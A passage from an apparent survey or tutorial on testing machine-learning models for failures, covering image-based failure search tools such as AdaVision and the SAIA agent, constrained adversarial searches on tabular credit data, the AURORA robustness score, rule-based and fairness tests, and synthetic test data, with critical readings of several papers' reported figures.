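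The automatic search also missed Persian cats walking in snow, which had a failure rate of 8.15% when the researchers prompted the generator for them directly, compared with 0.64% for the green background that the search found. The search only captions failures among images the generator produces unprompted, so it tends to overlook conditions the generator rarely produces. Wiles and colleagues say their method can show that failures exist but can't prove that there are none.

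### A person in the loop

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets a person direct the search for failures using real photographs. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The user marks some of the tested model's answers as passed, failed or off-topic, and the next search looks for images that resemble the failures.

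To do this, AdaVision combines the vectors of up to three images from the topic, preferably failures, into one vector $q_i$. It then picks a random point on the arc between $q_i$ and the vector $q_t$ of the topic's name:

$$q = \frac{q_i \sin((1-s)\theta) + q_t \sin(s\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When $s$ is near 0, the images closely resemble earlier failures, and when it is near 1, they reflect the topic in general. A small classifier, retrained after each round of labels, ranks likely failures first. When the user runs out of ideas, GPT-3 suggests new topics based on those that have produced many failures.

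Forty people tested strong models of the time for 15 to 20 minutes per round. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that only searched by topic name. Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, classified a kitchen countertop as a microwave.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, which automatically clusters a model's errors on a validation set and captions each cluster. For each topic or caption, they labelled 50 new matching images, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. The table gives the average failure rates, with a range for the two versions of Domino:

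| Model | Plain "a photo of" prompt | Domino | AdaVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3% | 7.3% to 8.6% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.7% | 20.4% to 25.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues summarise this as failure rates two to three times higher, which fits ResNet-50 but understates the gap for ViT-H/14. The averages also leave out Domino's unusable captions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of one version's output and 33% of the other's. However, AdaVision had five billion images and a person's judgement, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation set. The comparison shows that AdaVision as a whole works better, but not how much of the improvement is due to the person.

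The failures were also useful for repairing the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics, and its accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary images of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the gain didn't depend on having found the failures. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%, and accuracy on 19 control topics, such as real microwaves in kitchens, went from 91.3% to 91.9%.

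### Generating the training images too

*Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023) finds failures without a person in the loop and uses generated images to repair the classifier. Chegini and Feizi collected a classifier's errors on 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs and split them into a seed half and a held-out half. They asked ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each class, such as deserts, caves and volcanic areas for sea lions. CLIP then matched each seed photograph to the best-fitting background on the list, and Stable Diffusion generated new images of the object against the most frequent backgrounds.

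The assignment step is weak because CLIP can only pick from the list. If the classifier fails on an ordinary photograph of a sea lion on a beach, CLIP still assigns it to some uncommon background, and the resulting description of the failure is wrong.

For the repair, they retrained only the classifier's last layer, on a mixture of original and generated images:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{generated}}$$

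They set $\lambda = 0.5$. Larger values corrected more of the held-out errors but lowered accuracy on a separate test set of 20,000 photographs. With this setting, ResNet-50 got 27.2% of the held-out errors right. When they generated images from the class name alone, without a background, it got 10.7% right, so the backgrounds seem to have helped.

Chegini and Feizi report gains above roughly 21 percentage points for all models, but 14 of the 20 models listed in their appendix gained less than 21 points, and one gained only 12.7. They also conclude that more than 21% of the held-out errors came from wrong background associations. This doesn't follow, because images without any background information already corrected about a tenth of the errors.

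A larger problem is that the held-out set contains only errors, so accuracy on it starts at zero and can only rise, even if the repair breaks answers that were previously correct. Results on the separate test set suggest that this happened. ResNet-50 was wrong on 23.7% of the test photographs before the repair. If the repair had corrected 27.2% of these errors too, accuracy should have risen by about 6.4 points, but it rose by only 0.4, from 76.3% to 76.7%. Unless the test errors were much harder to correct, the repair must have broken correct answers on about 6% of the test set.

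### An agent that checks its own conclusions

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, let a language model decide what to test next. Their system, SAIA, receives a vision model and a target concept, such as "suit", and looks for attributes that raise or lower the model's score for that concept. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes short programs that combine six actions:

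- run the vision model on an image and read its score
- fetch the real images with the highest scores
- generate an image from text
- edit an image according to an instruction
- summarise what several images have in common
- display images and results in a running notebook

In one run, SAIA looked at the highest-scoring suits, tested whether the model scored black suits higher, and concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. When it checked this conclusion on new images, some corporate scenes scored low and some non-corporate scenes scored high, so it ran another round comparing men with women. It then concluded that the model relied on a man wearing the suit.

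To check the conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All 20 prompts include the suit, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute. A text-to-image model draws the images and the vision model scores them. SAIA stops if the average scores of the two groups differ by enough to meet a threshold that Li and colleagues set by experiment. Otherwise it studies the images that didn't fit and forms new hypotheses. After ten rounds it returns the conclusion that predicted the scores best, though most runs stop after two to four. A ten-round run costs about $3 in language model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

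To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted reliances of 18 types, including an object's colour or background and the age or gender of the person using it. Each model combines an object detector, with score $O(x)$, and a second network that checks for the attribute. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, the score is

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random value from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if there is no bird} \\ O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

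The formula comes from Li and colleagues' poster on the work, because the paper's wording leaves unclear whether a larger $\alpha$ reduces the score more or less. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bird away from the beach keeps a tenth of its score, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it keeps half.

The evaluation compared SAIA with three methods that don't revise their conclusions. MAIA, an earlier agent, tests hypotheses in a single round. A method in the style of Milan, an older tool, describes the highest-scoring images without experiments. The third method runs ten MAIA-style agents and keeps the best conclusion. The main measure was the predictiveness score, the share of 20 new images whose high or low scores are correctly predicted from the conclusion. SAIA's average rose over the rounds and ended above the averages of all three alternatives for both values of $\alpha$.

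SAIA's stopping rule relies on nearly the same calculation as the predictiveness score, so an independent measure should carry more weight. In one such measure, GPT-4 read the true description of each planted reliance and chose which of two conclusions was closer to it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it chose SAIA's conclusion over those of the three alternatives 59%, 60% and 62% of the time. Since 50% would mean no difference, SAIA's advantage is real but modest.

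SAIA did less well when the planted reliance went against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's prior associations narrow the range of hypotheses it generates. SAIA also struggled when either of two attributes was enough, identifying both in only one of five such models. For benches that were wooden or on a beach, it settled on traditional park benches in natural settings. It did better on five models that required both attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. It identified both attributes in four of these, while MAIA did so in none.

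Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two widely used models, CLIP's image encoder and the object detector YOLOv8. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists partly by traditional laboratories. For YOLOv8, it concluded that the detector favours rear and 45-degree views of bikers, and that it relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers checked these conclusions on real photographs and report the average scores:

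| Model and concept | Generated images, with and without the attribute | Real images, with and without the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

CLIP's scores measure how well an image matches a sentence, and YOLOv8's measure confidence in a detection, so the two aren't comparable. Li and colleagues say the real photographs strongly support the findings. The support is good for pedestrians and bikers, but the gap for wine glasses almost disappears in them.

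### When the generator produces the finding

The tests on generated images assume that changing one attribute in the prompt changes only that attribute in the image, but generators often change others too. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. Suppose a tie detector scores men higher, and the generator draws men for "a person wearing a tie in an office" but often draws women for "a person wearing a tie at home". A tester would see higher scores for the office images and wrongly conclude that the detector relies on the setting.

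Li and colleagues tested how well SAIA handles such problems. They took a tie detector that relies on men and changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in fixed proportions. SAIA identified this reliance at every proportion, but it needed more rounds when most of the images showed men. In another test, they replaced half of the prompts with empty text, so the generator produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases, and often responded by switching to editing or ignoring the bad images. The gender test used only one detector, so it provides little evidence about biases that are harder to see.

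A generator can also draw the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues found that this happened 1.45% of the time even with unambiguous prompts, which is higher than the failure rate for any of their three plain prompts. Prompts with several objects are riskier, and one for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced an image with no visible saltshaker. The same problem could affect the fly on a flower. Photographs of insects on flowers often show bees, so a generator might sometimes draw something closer to a bee. The label "bee" would then be correct, so somebody has to look at the failing images.

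Image generators can draw objects correctly but show some varieties too often or too rarely. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9% of the crayfish Imagen generated were blue. If a classifier failed on every blue crayfish, those failures would add nine percentage points to its failure rate on generated crayfish images, but only 0.01 points in nature.

Newer generators still have such faults. *FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts text-to-image models' errors into 27 types, based on user complaints, and has people label the outputs of five models. One of these models is Flux-dev, which Li and colleagues used to generate images for SAIA's checks.

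More recent testing tools try to control the images before counting failures, including two that test models that answer questions about images. *Differences That Matter* (2025) instructs its editing model to keep every change plausible in the real world, and trains the system that proposes the tests instead of relying on prompts alone. *VLTest* (2026) removes any altered image whose correct answer has probably changed before running the model under test. It alters an image by dividing it into a grid of cells, each with a code from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements, and replacing one code wherever it occurs. These codes have no names, so a tester who finds a failure this way still has to work out how to describe it.

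### A paired edit with counts

SAIA's pedestrian finding is a good candidate for image editing because it combines pose and setting. On their poster, Li and colleagues say the model relies on "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts". People on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera, in better light or less hidden by parked cars. If a tester generates separate images of people on crosswalks and people elsewhere, any of these differences could explain a gap in the scores. Editing the crosswalk out of a photograph should keep the person, pose, distance and light the same.

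Suppose she has 240 photographs, each with one clearly visible pedestrian on a crosswalk. She tells an editing model to replace the crosswalk with plain asphalt. SAIA's instructions recommend "replace" over "remove" for such edits. A colleague who hasn't seen the detector's output then discards 40 pairs in which the edit changed the pedestrian or left some of the stripes. The tester runs the detector on both versions of the remaining 200 photographs and counts a pedestrian as missed if the detection score is below the threshold at which the car would react.

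| | Detected after the edit | Missed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the edit | 150 | 34 |
| Missed before the edit | 6 | 10 |

The detector missed 16 pedestrians before the edit (8%) and 44 afterward (22%), an increase of 14 percentage points. After the edit, it missed 34 pedestrians it had previously detected and detected six it had previously missed. The other 160 pairs had the same result in both versions, so they don't affect the difference.

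Some of the 34 may be due to the editing, since the editing model can blur a leg or change the texture of the whole image. To check, the tester makes a control edit on the same 200 photographs, repainting a similar area of plain road and leaving the crosswalk alone. Suppose the detector now misses 13 pedestrians it had found before and finds six it had missed, which raises the miss rate by 3.5 points. That leaves about 10.5 points that she can attribute to the crosswalk. She could also add crosswalks to photographs that lack them and see whether the detector finds more people.

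Edits can also change more than the tester intends. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast methods for generating counterfactual images change correlated attributes together, such as hair colour and gender. An editing model that has rarely seen people walking on plain asphalt might likewise add a pavement or move the person to the side of the road, so somebody has to compare the two images in each pair, not just check that the crosswalk is gone.

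### From reliance to missed pedestrians

A model can rely on an attribute without failing, because a lower score may still lead to the right decision. In the planted models, the same type of reliance caused few or many failures depending on its strength. Li and colleagues found that with $\alpha$ up to 0.3, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, because most scores stayed high enough to leave the decision unchanged. With $\alpha$ at about 0.7, accuracy for models that rely on colour was below 20%.

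Average scores are also a poor guide to how many pedestrians a detector misses. Suppose the car reacts only to detections with a score of at least 0.25. On the real photographs without the attribute, YOLOv8's average score was 0.07, which is only possible if it missed at least 70% of the pedestrians. With the attribute, the average was 0.49, which could result from any miss rate between zero and about 69%. The two miss rates could therefore be almost equal or as much as 100 percentage points apart.

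The tester needs to count the detector's misses on labelled photographs from the roads where the car will drive. Suppose the photographs show 500 visible pedestrians on crosswalks and 500 elsewhere, and the detector misses 40 of the first group (8%) and 155 of the second (31%). Being away from a crosswalk is then a suspected failure mode with a measured miss rate, and she can test it on a confirmation set.

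The difference between the groups is 23 percentage points, but in her edits the crosswalk accounted for only about 10.5 of them. The rest probably comes from other differences, such as distance, darkness or parked cars. Even if a correction completely removed the detector's reliance on crosswalks, it might still miss about 20% of the pedestrians away from them. To find out why, she would need further edits or photographs matched for distance and light.

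The same reliance could cause the opposite error, in which the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty crosswalk and the car brakes unnecessarily. None of the photographs so far could reveal this, because all of them contain a pedestrian. To test for it, she would have to edit the people out of the crosswalk photographs or collect pictures of empty crosswalks, then count the false detections.

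## Generating failing rows for tabular models

Much of the work of probing a tabular model goes into making sure that the generated rows could exist. A loan application with an impossible combination of values looks like any other row of numbers, and a credit model still returns a score for it. Such errors are easier to catch in images, where anyone who compares an edited photograph with the original can see that a pedestrian has moved or lost a leg.

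### What makes a row possible

Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 a year and owes $10,000, so her debt ratio is 0.25. A search raises her income to $50,000. The ratio must fall to 0.20, because the bank computes it from the other two columns. If the search leaves it at 0.25, no applicant could have this row, and the model's output on it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

Other dependencies are harder to spot. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give an example from Lending Club, an American lender whose loan records are a common source of test data. The monthly instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the term in months $T$:

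$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month costs $332 a month over 36 months. If a search changes the term to 60 months, it must also cut the instalment to $222.

Columns also differ in type. Income can take almost any value, the number of late payments is a whole number, and home ownership is one of a few categories. Programs usually store a category as several columns, with a 1 in one of them and 0s in the rest (one-hot encoding), so (1, 0, 0) might mean "rents". A method designed for images, which nudges every number a little, could return (0.7, 0.4, 0.1), which doesn't represent any category. Applicants can't change some columns, such as their age or past defaults. Many of the best models for tables consist of decision trees, so a search has no gradient to follow.

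Testers have four main ways to find failing rows, and each has its own source of correct answers:

| Procedure | What counts as a failure | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained search | A small, valid change to a row makes a correct prediction wrong | The original row's label, carried over to the altered row |
| Test by rule | The outputs for two related rows break a rule | The rule |
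| Synthetic test data | The prediction differs from the generated label | The generator |
| Hypotheses from a language model | The prediction is wrong on a real row that fits the hypothesis | The recorded outcome |

### Searching under constraints

A constrained search starts with a row $x$ that the model classifies correctly as $y$. It looks for a nearby row $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \epsilon, \qquad x' \models \Omega$$

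where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change and the last condition means that $x'$ satisfies every constraint in the set $\Omega$. The constraints specify which columns are fixed, the range and type of each column, and the relations between columns. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a variant that looks for the smallest valid change that flips the decision.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues converted each constraint into a penalty that is zero when a row satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. The penalty is $\max(0, a-b)$ for $a \leq b$, $|a-b|$ for $a = b$, and the distance to the nearest permitted value for a category. An applicant's row with an income of $50,000, debts of $10,000 and an outdated debt-to-income ratio of 0.25 gets a penalty of $|0.25 - 0.20| = 0.05$.

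They built two searches from these penalties. C-PGD follows the gradient of the model's loss minus the penalties, so it requires a model with gradients. MoEvA2 is a genetic search that needs only the model's scores and therefore also works on trees:

1. It starts with many copies of the original row, which already satisfies the constraints.
2. It mixes pairs of rows and randomly alters columns that are allowed to change.
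3. It scores each new row on three things: the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the original row and the total penalty.
4. It favours rows that no other row beats on all three, then repeats the process.

The researchers tested both on a neural network for Lending Club data, starting from 4,000 bad loans. They compared them with ordinary PGD, a gradient attack designed for images. The table gives the share of loans for which each search succeeded:

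| Search | Changed the prediction | Found a valid row within the distance limit | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, then a solver to repair the row | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| C-PGD | 22.0% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

Repairing rows after the attack didn't work, because the repaired rows no longer fooled the model. Against a random forest, MoEvA2 found valid rows that fooled the model for 41.5% of the loans. The forest may be more robust than the network, or it may just be harder for this method to search.

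Writing down every relation takes knowledge of the data. CaFA, a method that *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes, extracts relations from the data and uses a solver to enforce them. This saves work, but an extracted relation may be a coincidence. If nobody under 22 in the data owns a home, CaFA might enforce that as a rule, and the search would never test a homeowner under 22.

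### Constraints inside the search

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved the gradient search by repairing the row at every step. Whenever a column has a formula, the search recomputes it from the other columns, so it uses the debt ratio of 0.20 to choose the next change. The full method, CAA, runs this quick search first and uses the slower genetic search only on rows where the gradient search fails.

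Researchers attacked five kinds of neural network on Lending Club data. The networks correctly identified between 66.4% and 69.5% of the bad loans before the attack, and between 0.0% and 53.6% after it. A bank comparing the networks on ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the one that identified the most bad loans after the attack. But these figures cover only bad loans, so a model that rejected every applicant would score 100% both before and after the attack.

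A search may find nothing because it stopped too early. On a dataset of network traffic, one neural network was still 94.0% accurate after an attack with 100 rounds of genetic search. With 200 rounds, its accuracy fell below 40%, and with 1,000 it fell to zero.

Reusing the original row's label is another weak point. Lending Club's records show whether a borrower repaid the loan she received. If the search reduces the loan or lowers the instalment, she might have been able to repay the altered loan, and the model's new prediction might be right. Keeping the altered row close to the original makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The tester should therefore hold constant the columns that could change the outcome, or have a credit expert review the altered rows.

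The same three researchers, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), then built *TabularBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. For networks with standard training, they found no relationship between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones. A tester therefore can't run an unconstrained attack as a shortcut and assume that the models will rank the same under a constrained one.

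TabularBench covers only neural networks. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds XGBoost and a mixed ensemble, and compares ways of handling the constraints. On Lending Club, an unconstrained attack on a neural network, followed by filtering out invalid rows, left an average of 3.7 rows that changed the prediction. Enforcing the constraints during the attack and holding constant the columns that a borrower can't control raised the average to 2,832.3. The instalment formula probably explains much of the gap, since a search that doesn't enforce an equation will almost never satisfy it by chance.

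An unconstrained attack can therefore make a model look worse than it is if the tester counts the impossible rows as failures, or better if she merely discards them. Recent work still uses unconstrained attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) changes each column independently and acknowledges that this can break dependencies in the data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies pretrained models that take labelled rows as context, leaves constraints between columns to future evaluations.

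### AURORA: a single score for robustness

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, an open-source tool that combines the results of several attacks into a score from 0 to 100. It includes five attacks, four of which need only the model's outputs. One of the four, A2PM, bases its changes on patterns in the data. AURORA runs the others either in their original form or with a final step that rounds the altered row's whole-number columns and, for each category, sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0.

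AURORA treats a row as invalid if a category contains anything other than 0s and 1s, or has more than one 1 or none. It also measures the distance $D$ between the altered row and the original. The distance combines scaled differences in the numerical columns with the number of one-hot columns that changed, so replacing one category with another adds 2. The threshold for a plausible change is

$$T = 2C + \sum_j |\text{median}(X_j)|$$

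where $C$ is the number of categorical features and $X_j$ contains the original values of numerical feature $j$. If the distance exceeds $T$, AURORA adds a penalty for each invalid feature. With $x$ as the amount by which the distance exceeds the threshold, the attack's success rates are multiplied by the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & 0 < x \leq T \\ \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & x > T \end{cases}$$

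The weight falls to 0.1 when the distance is twice the threshold, and approaches zero beyond that. The score is then

$$100 - \frac{S + M + A}{3}$$

Here $S$ is the weighted percentage of rows that the attack moved into a chosen class, $M$ is the weighted percentage of predictions that changed, and $A$ is the percentage fall in accuracy, which has no weight.

Silva and colleagues tested a CatBoost model, which consists of decision trees, on a dataset for detecting network intrusions. The model used two numerical and two categorical features and was 99.74% accurate. They attacked 1,000 rows. The table shows results for two of the attacks, in the versions that accept any wrong class:

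| Attack | Distance (threshold about 4) | Predictions changed | After weighting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 seconds |
| HopSkipJump, tidied | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 196 seconds |
| HopSkipJump, original | 147.2 | 81.8% | 0.12% | 193 seconds |

The original version of HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can contain only 0 or 1, so its low weight is appropriate. With A2PM and the tidied attacks, the model's overall score was 65, which AURORA labels "robust". The worst-case score, which uses the most effective attack for each objective, was 13, or "not robust". With the original attacks, the overall score was 83 and the worst-case score was 73.

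The worst-case score of 13 is more meaningful than the average of 65, because adding an attack that doesn't work on a model can raise its average. The 65 includes an attack called ZOO, which never changed a prediction. By the paper's figures, leaving ZOO out would lower the average to about 54.

The scores from the original attacks have a worse problem. When the changes are wildly implausible, $S$ and $M$ are almost zero, so the score can't fall below about 67 even if accuracy drops to zero. Silva and colleagues warn against treating the score of 83 as a real assessment and present it as an example of how a user could misjudge a model. It would be safer not to report a score for such a test, because a hurried reader will see only "very robust".

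AURORA also checks the validity of each feature separately. Changing both categorical features, network protocol and connection state, would produce HopSkipJump's distance of 4.0, which the threshold allows without a penalty. But some states occur only with certain protocols, and Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies to future work. AURORA would also accept a debt ratio that contradicts income and debt, so a tester of credit models would have to add their own check.

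### When a worst-case row matters

A worst-case row matters when someone has both a reason and the ability to create it. A loan applicant can overstate her income, but she can't edit the credit bureau's records. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of this distinction on a dataset of online payments. Requiring rows to stay valid during the attack increased the number of valid failures, but restricting the attack to columns that a fraudster can influence suppressed those failures. Without that restriction, an audit would have reported failures that no fraudster could cause.

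Some changes also take more effort than others. An applicant can easily type a higher income into a form if the bank never asks for payslips, but building up a longer credit history takes years. The distance limit doesn't account for this difference, so the tester should decide column by column what an applicant could plausibly change before she applies.

If nobody can manipulate the inputs, a worst-case row matters only if similar rows occur in use. One TabularBench dataset covers intensive-care patients, and the model predicts whether they will survive. On patients who died, the attack reduced one network's accuracy from 77.5% to 60.9%. Patients don't choose their blood values to get a particular prediction, but laboratories make measurement errors. A tester could add realistic random errors to 1,000 real patients' values and count how many predictions change. If only three change, the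 tester should probably look for more common failures first.

### Tests by rule

Rule-based tests check metamorphic relations, so they avoid the problem of carried-over labels. Suppose a bank requires that an extra missed payment never lower an applicant's predicted risk. The tester takes an applicant who has missed two of 40 payments and changes one on-time payment to a missed one. To keep the row consistent, the tester must also reduce the share of payments made on time from 95% to 92.5% and update the number of months since the last missed payment.

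She runs the model on both versions of 5,000 real applicants and finds that the risk falls for 150 of them. Because she took ordinary applicants instead of searching for bad cases, she can estimate that the model breaks the rule for about 3% of similar applicants. She should also record how far the risk falls, because a drop of 0.01 percentage points rarely matters.

A model can break a rule and still be accurate. People with one old missed payment may repay more reliably than people who have rarely borrowed, and a tree model can learn that pattern. The bank may still reject the model because it doesn't want to reward applicants for missing a payment.

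Even the simple test for discrimination, which changes only a protected attribute such as sex and requires the decision to stay the same, can produce strange rows. The Adult dataset of census records has a family relationship column with values including "husband" and "wife". If the tester changes a man's sex and leaves "husband" in place, the model gets a combination that rarely occurs in the data. If she also changes the relationship to "wife", she is testing two columns at once. She could run both versions and report the results separately.

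The test can also miss discrimination. A model without a column for sex passes automatically, even if it relies on an occupation held mostly by women. To detect that, the tester has to compare error rates between real men and women whose outcomes are known.

Failures of the simple test may be rare among random rows. The logistic regression that Kıral and his co-authors trained on Adult changed its decision only for women just below the threshold. A search can look for such cases by minimising

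$$G(x) = -\,|f(x, \text{female}) - f(x, \text{male})|$$

where $x$ contains the other columns. This objective finds the largest gaps in score, so the tester adds a term for distance from the threshold if she wants changed decisions. Search-based fairness testers typically work in two stages. They sample widely until they find some pairs with different decisions, then make small changes to the other columns around those pairs to find more.

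The second stage can produce thousands of failures from a few starting points. Their number depends largely on how long the search runs, so it doesn't measure how much the model discriminates. A tester can measure that by changing the sex column in a random sample of real applicants. The generated pairs are more useful for showing which combinations of other columns make the model sensitive to sex.

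### Synthetic rows for thin or shifted regions

A test set may contain too few people from a group to measure the model's accuracy on it. If it has 20 older Black applicants and the model is right about 17, the estimated accuracy is 85%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie et al., 2023) proposes filling such gaps with generated rows. Its method, 3S, trains a generator on the whole test set, so the generator can apply what it learned from the other rows to the small group. 3S then generates many labelled rows for that group and runs the model on them.

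Because the generator may be wrong, 3S trains several, each from a different random start, and calculates the model's accuracy $A_k$ on the rows from each. With $K$ generators, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (A_k - \hat\mu)^2$$

If five generators give accuracies of 75%, 78%, 80%, 82% and 85%, the estimate is 80% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. Two standard deviations either way give a range of roughly 72% to 88%. A million rows from one generator would give a much narrower range, but that range would not account for the possibility that the generator is wrong.

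Van Breugel and colleagues report that 3S estimated accuracy on small groups better than the real test data alone did, and that its ranges usually contained the true value. The method's main risk is that the generator also supplies the labels. If older Black applicants differ from everyone else in a way that 20 rows barely show, all five generators may fail to reproduce the difference. Their estimates would then be similar, and the range would be narrow but wrong. A low estimate is a good reason to collect more real cases from the group, but a high one isn't enough to conclude that the model works well for them.

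The same method can simulate a change in the population. To test the model on applicants who are ten years older on average, the tester draws ages from the shifted distribution and has the generator fill in the other columns to match. This assumes that the relationship between age and the other columns stays the same. In a recession, people with the same income and debts may become more likely to default, and a generator trained on data from better years would not show this.

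### Credit models under economic stress

In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tested whether attacks do more damage when markets are stressed. The study split real Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, into 166,027 loans from calm markets (VIX below 15) and 100,976 from stressed markets (VIX above 20). It trained a separate tree model on each group, then used a gradient attack to change the columns of 2,000 test loans per group by up to 0.1.

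| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUROC after the attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | 212.5% | 197.8% |

AUROC, which here measures how reliably the model ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers, fell 1.97 times as far for the stressed model. Baviskar concludes from this that economic stress nearly doubles the impact of an attack. But accuracy fell slightly further in the calm group, and expected losses also rose further there, so the conclusion depends on the measure used.

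The perfect scores before the attack are a bigger concern. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues' models reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on Lending Club data. TabularBench warns that many prepared versions of this dataset leak the outcome, for example through columns that the lender fills in after granting the loan. Attacking a model that reads the outcome from such a column reveals little about a real credit model, which has to predict defaults. Baviskar attributes the perfect scores to features that separate the classes well, but leaked columns would also separate them well.

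The rates of missed defaults can't be right as described. In the calm group, 17.4% of loans defaulted, so a bank that flags only the riskiest 10% of loans must miss at least 42% of the defaults, but the paper reports 2.9%. The gradient method is also puzzling, because it estimates gradients from steps of 0.0001, which would usually leave a tree model's output unchanged. The attack also doesn't enforce relations between columns.

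Because the study used a separate model for each group, it also can't distinguish the effect of the economy from the effect of training on different loans. A better test would be to attack one model on loans from both periods, using only columns known at the time of the application and enforcing the same constraints for both periods.

### Hypotheses from a language model

A tester can also look for failures among real rows by checking many conditions, but this produces false alarms. If she divides each of a table's 20 columns into five groups, she can pair groups from different columns in 4,750 ways. If she then flags every pair whose error rate is significantly raised at the 5% level, she should expect about 240 false alarms even if the model has no failure modes.

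Context-aware testing reduces the number of checks by asking a language model where failures are likely. The language model receives a description of the task and the columns, then proposes conditions under which the tested model may fail and explains why. It might suggest that a credit model underestimates the risk of people who recently became self-employed, because their last declared income came from a job. The tester turns this into a filter, such as "self-employed for less than two years", and compares the error rate of matching rows with the error rate of the rest. With 20 hypotheses, she should expect only one false alarm.

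Suppose 400 of 10,000 labelled applicants match the filter, and the credit model is wrong about 24% of them and 15% of the others. The standard error of the 24% rate is about two percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. If only 15 applicants matched, four errors would give a similar rate (27%) but would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The tester would have to collect more cases or fall back on synthetic rows.

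The language model's reasoning only helps to choose what to test, and it may miss the true cause of a failure. The agent SAIA was worse at finding a model's reliance on an attribute when that reliance went against a stereotype, and a language model that proposes hypotheses about loan applicants could have the same weakness. The method also needs meaningful column names. One of FraudBench's datasets contains card payments whose columns are anonymised mixtures of the original ones, which would give a language model almost no basis for proposing hypotheses.

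Lending Club's data show repayment only for loans that it approved. Even good hypotheses, when tested against these outcomes, can't reveal people whom the lender wrongly refused, and a generator trained on the same records has no examples of them either. A rule-based test can still include these people.

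## Grouping failures and confirming that a failure mode is real

A successful search might leave an engineer with 300 bicycles that a detector missed. To decide which photographs to collect and what to warn users about, she needs to know what many of them have in common, such as being partly hidden by the person pushing them. Many tools help people find such patterns, but in a controlled study from 2023, about half of the patterns that people described turned out to be wrong when the researchers checked them on other photographs.

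### How much extra error makes a slice

Suppose the detector misses 10% of all bicycles and 22% of the partly hidden ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual definition of an error slice, which is a group $S$ with

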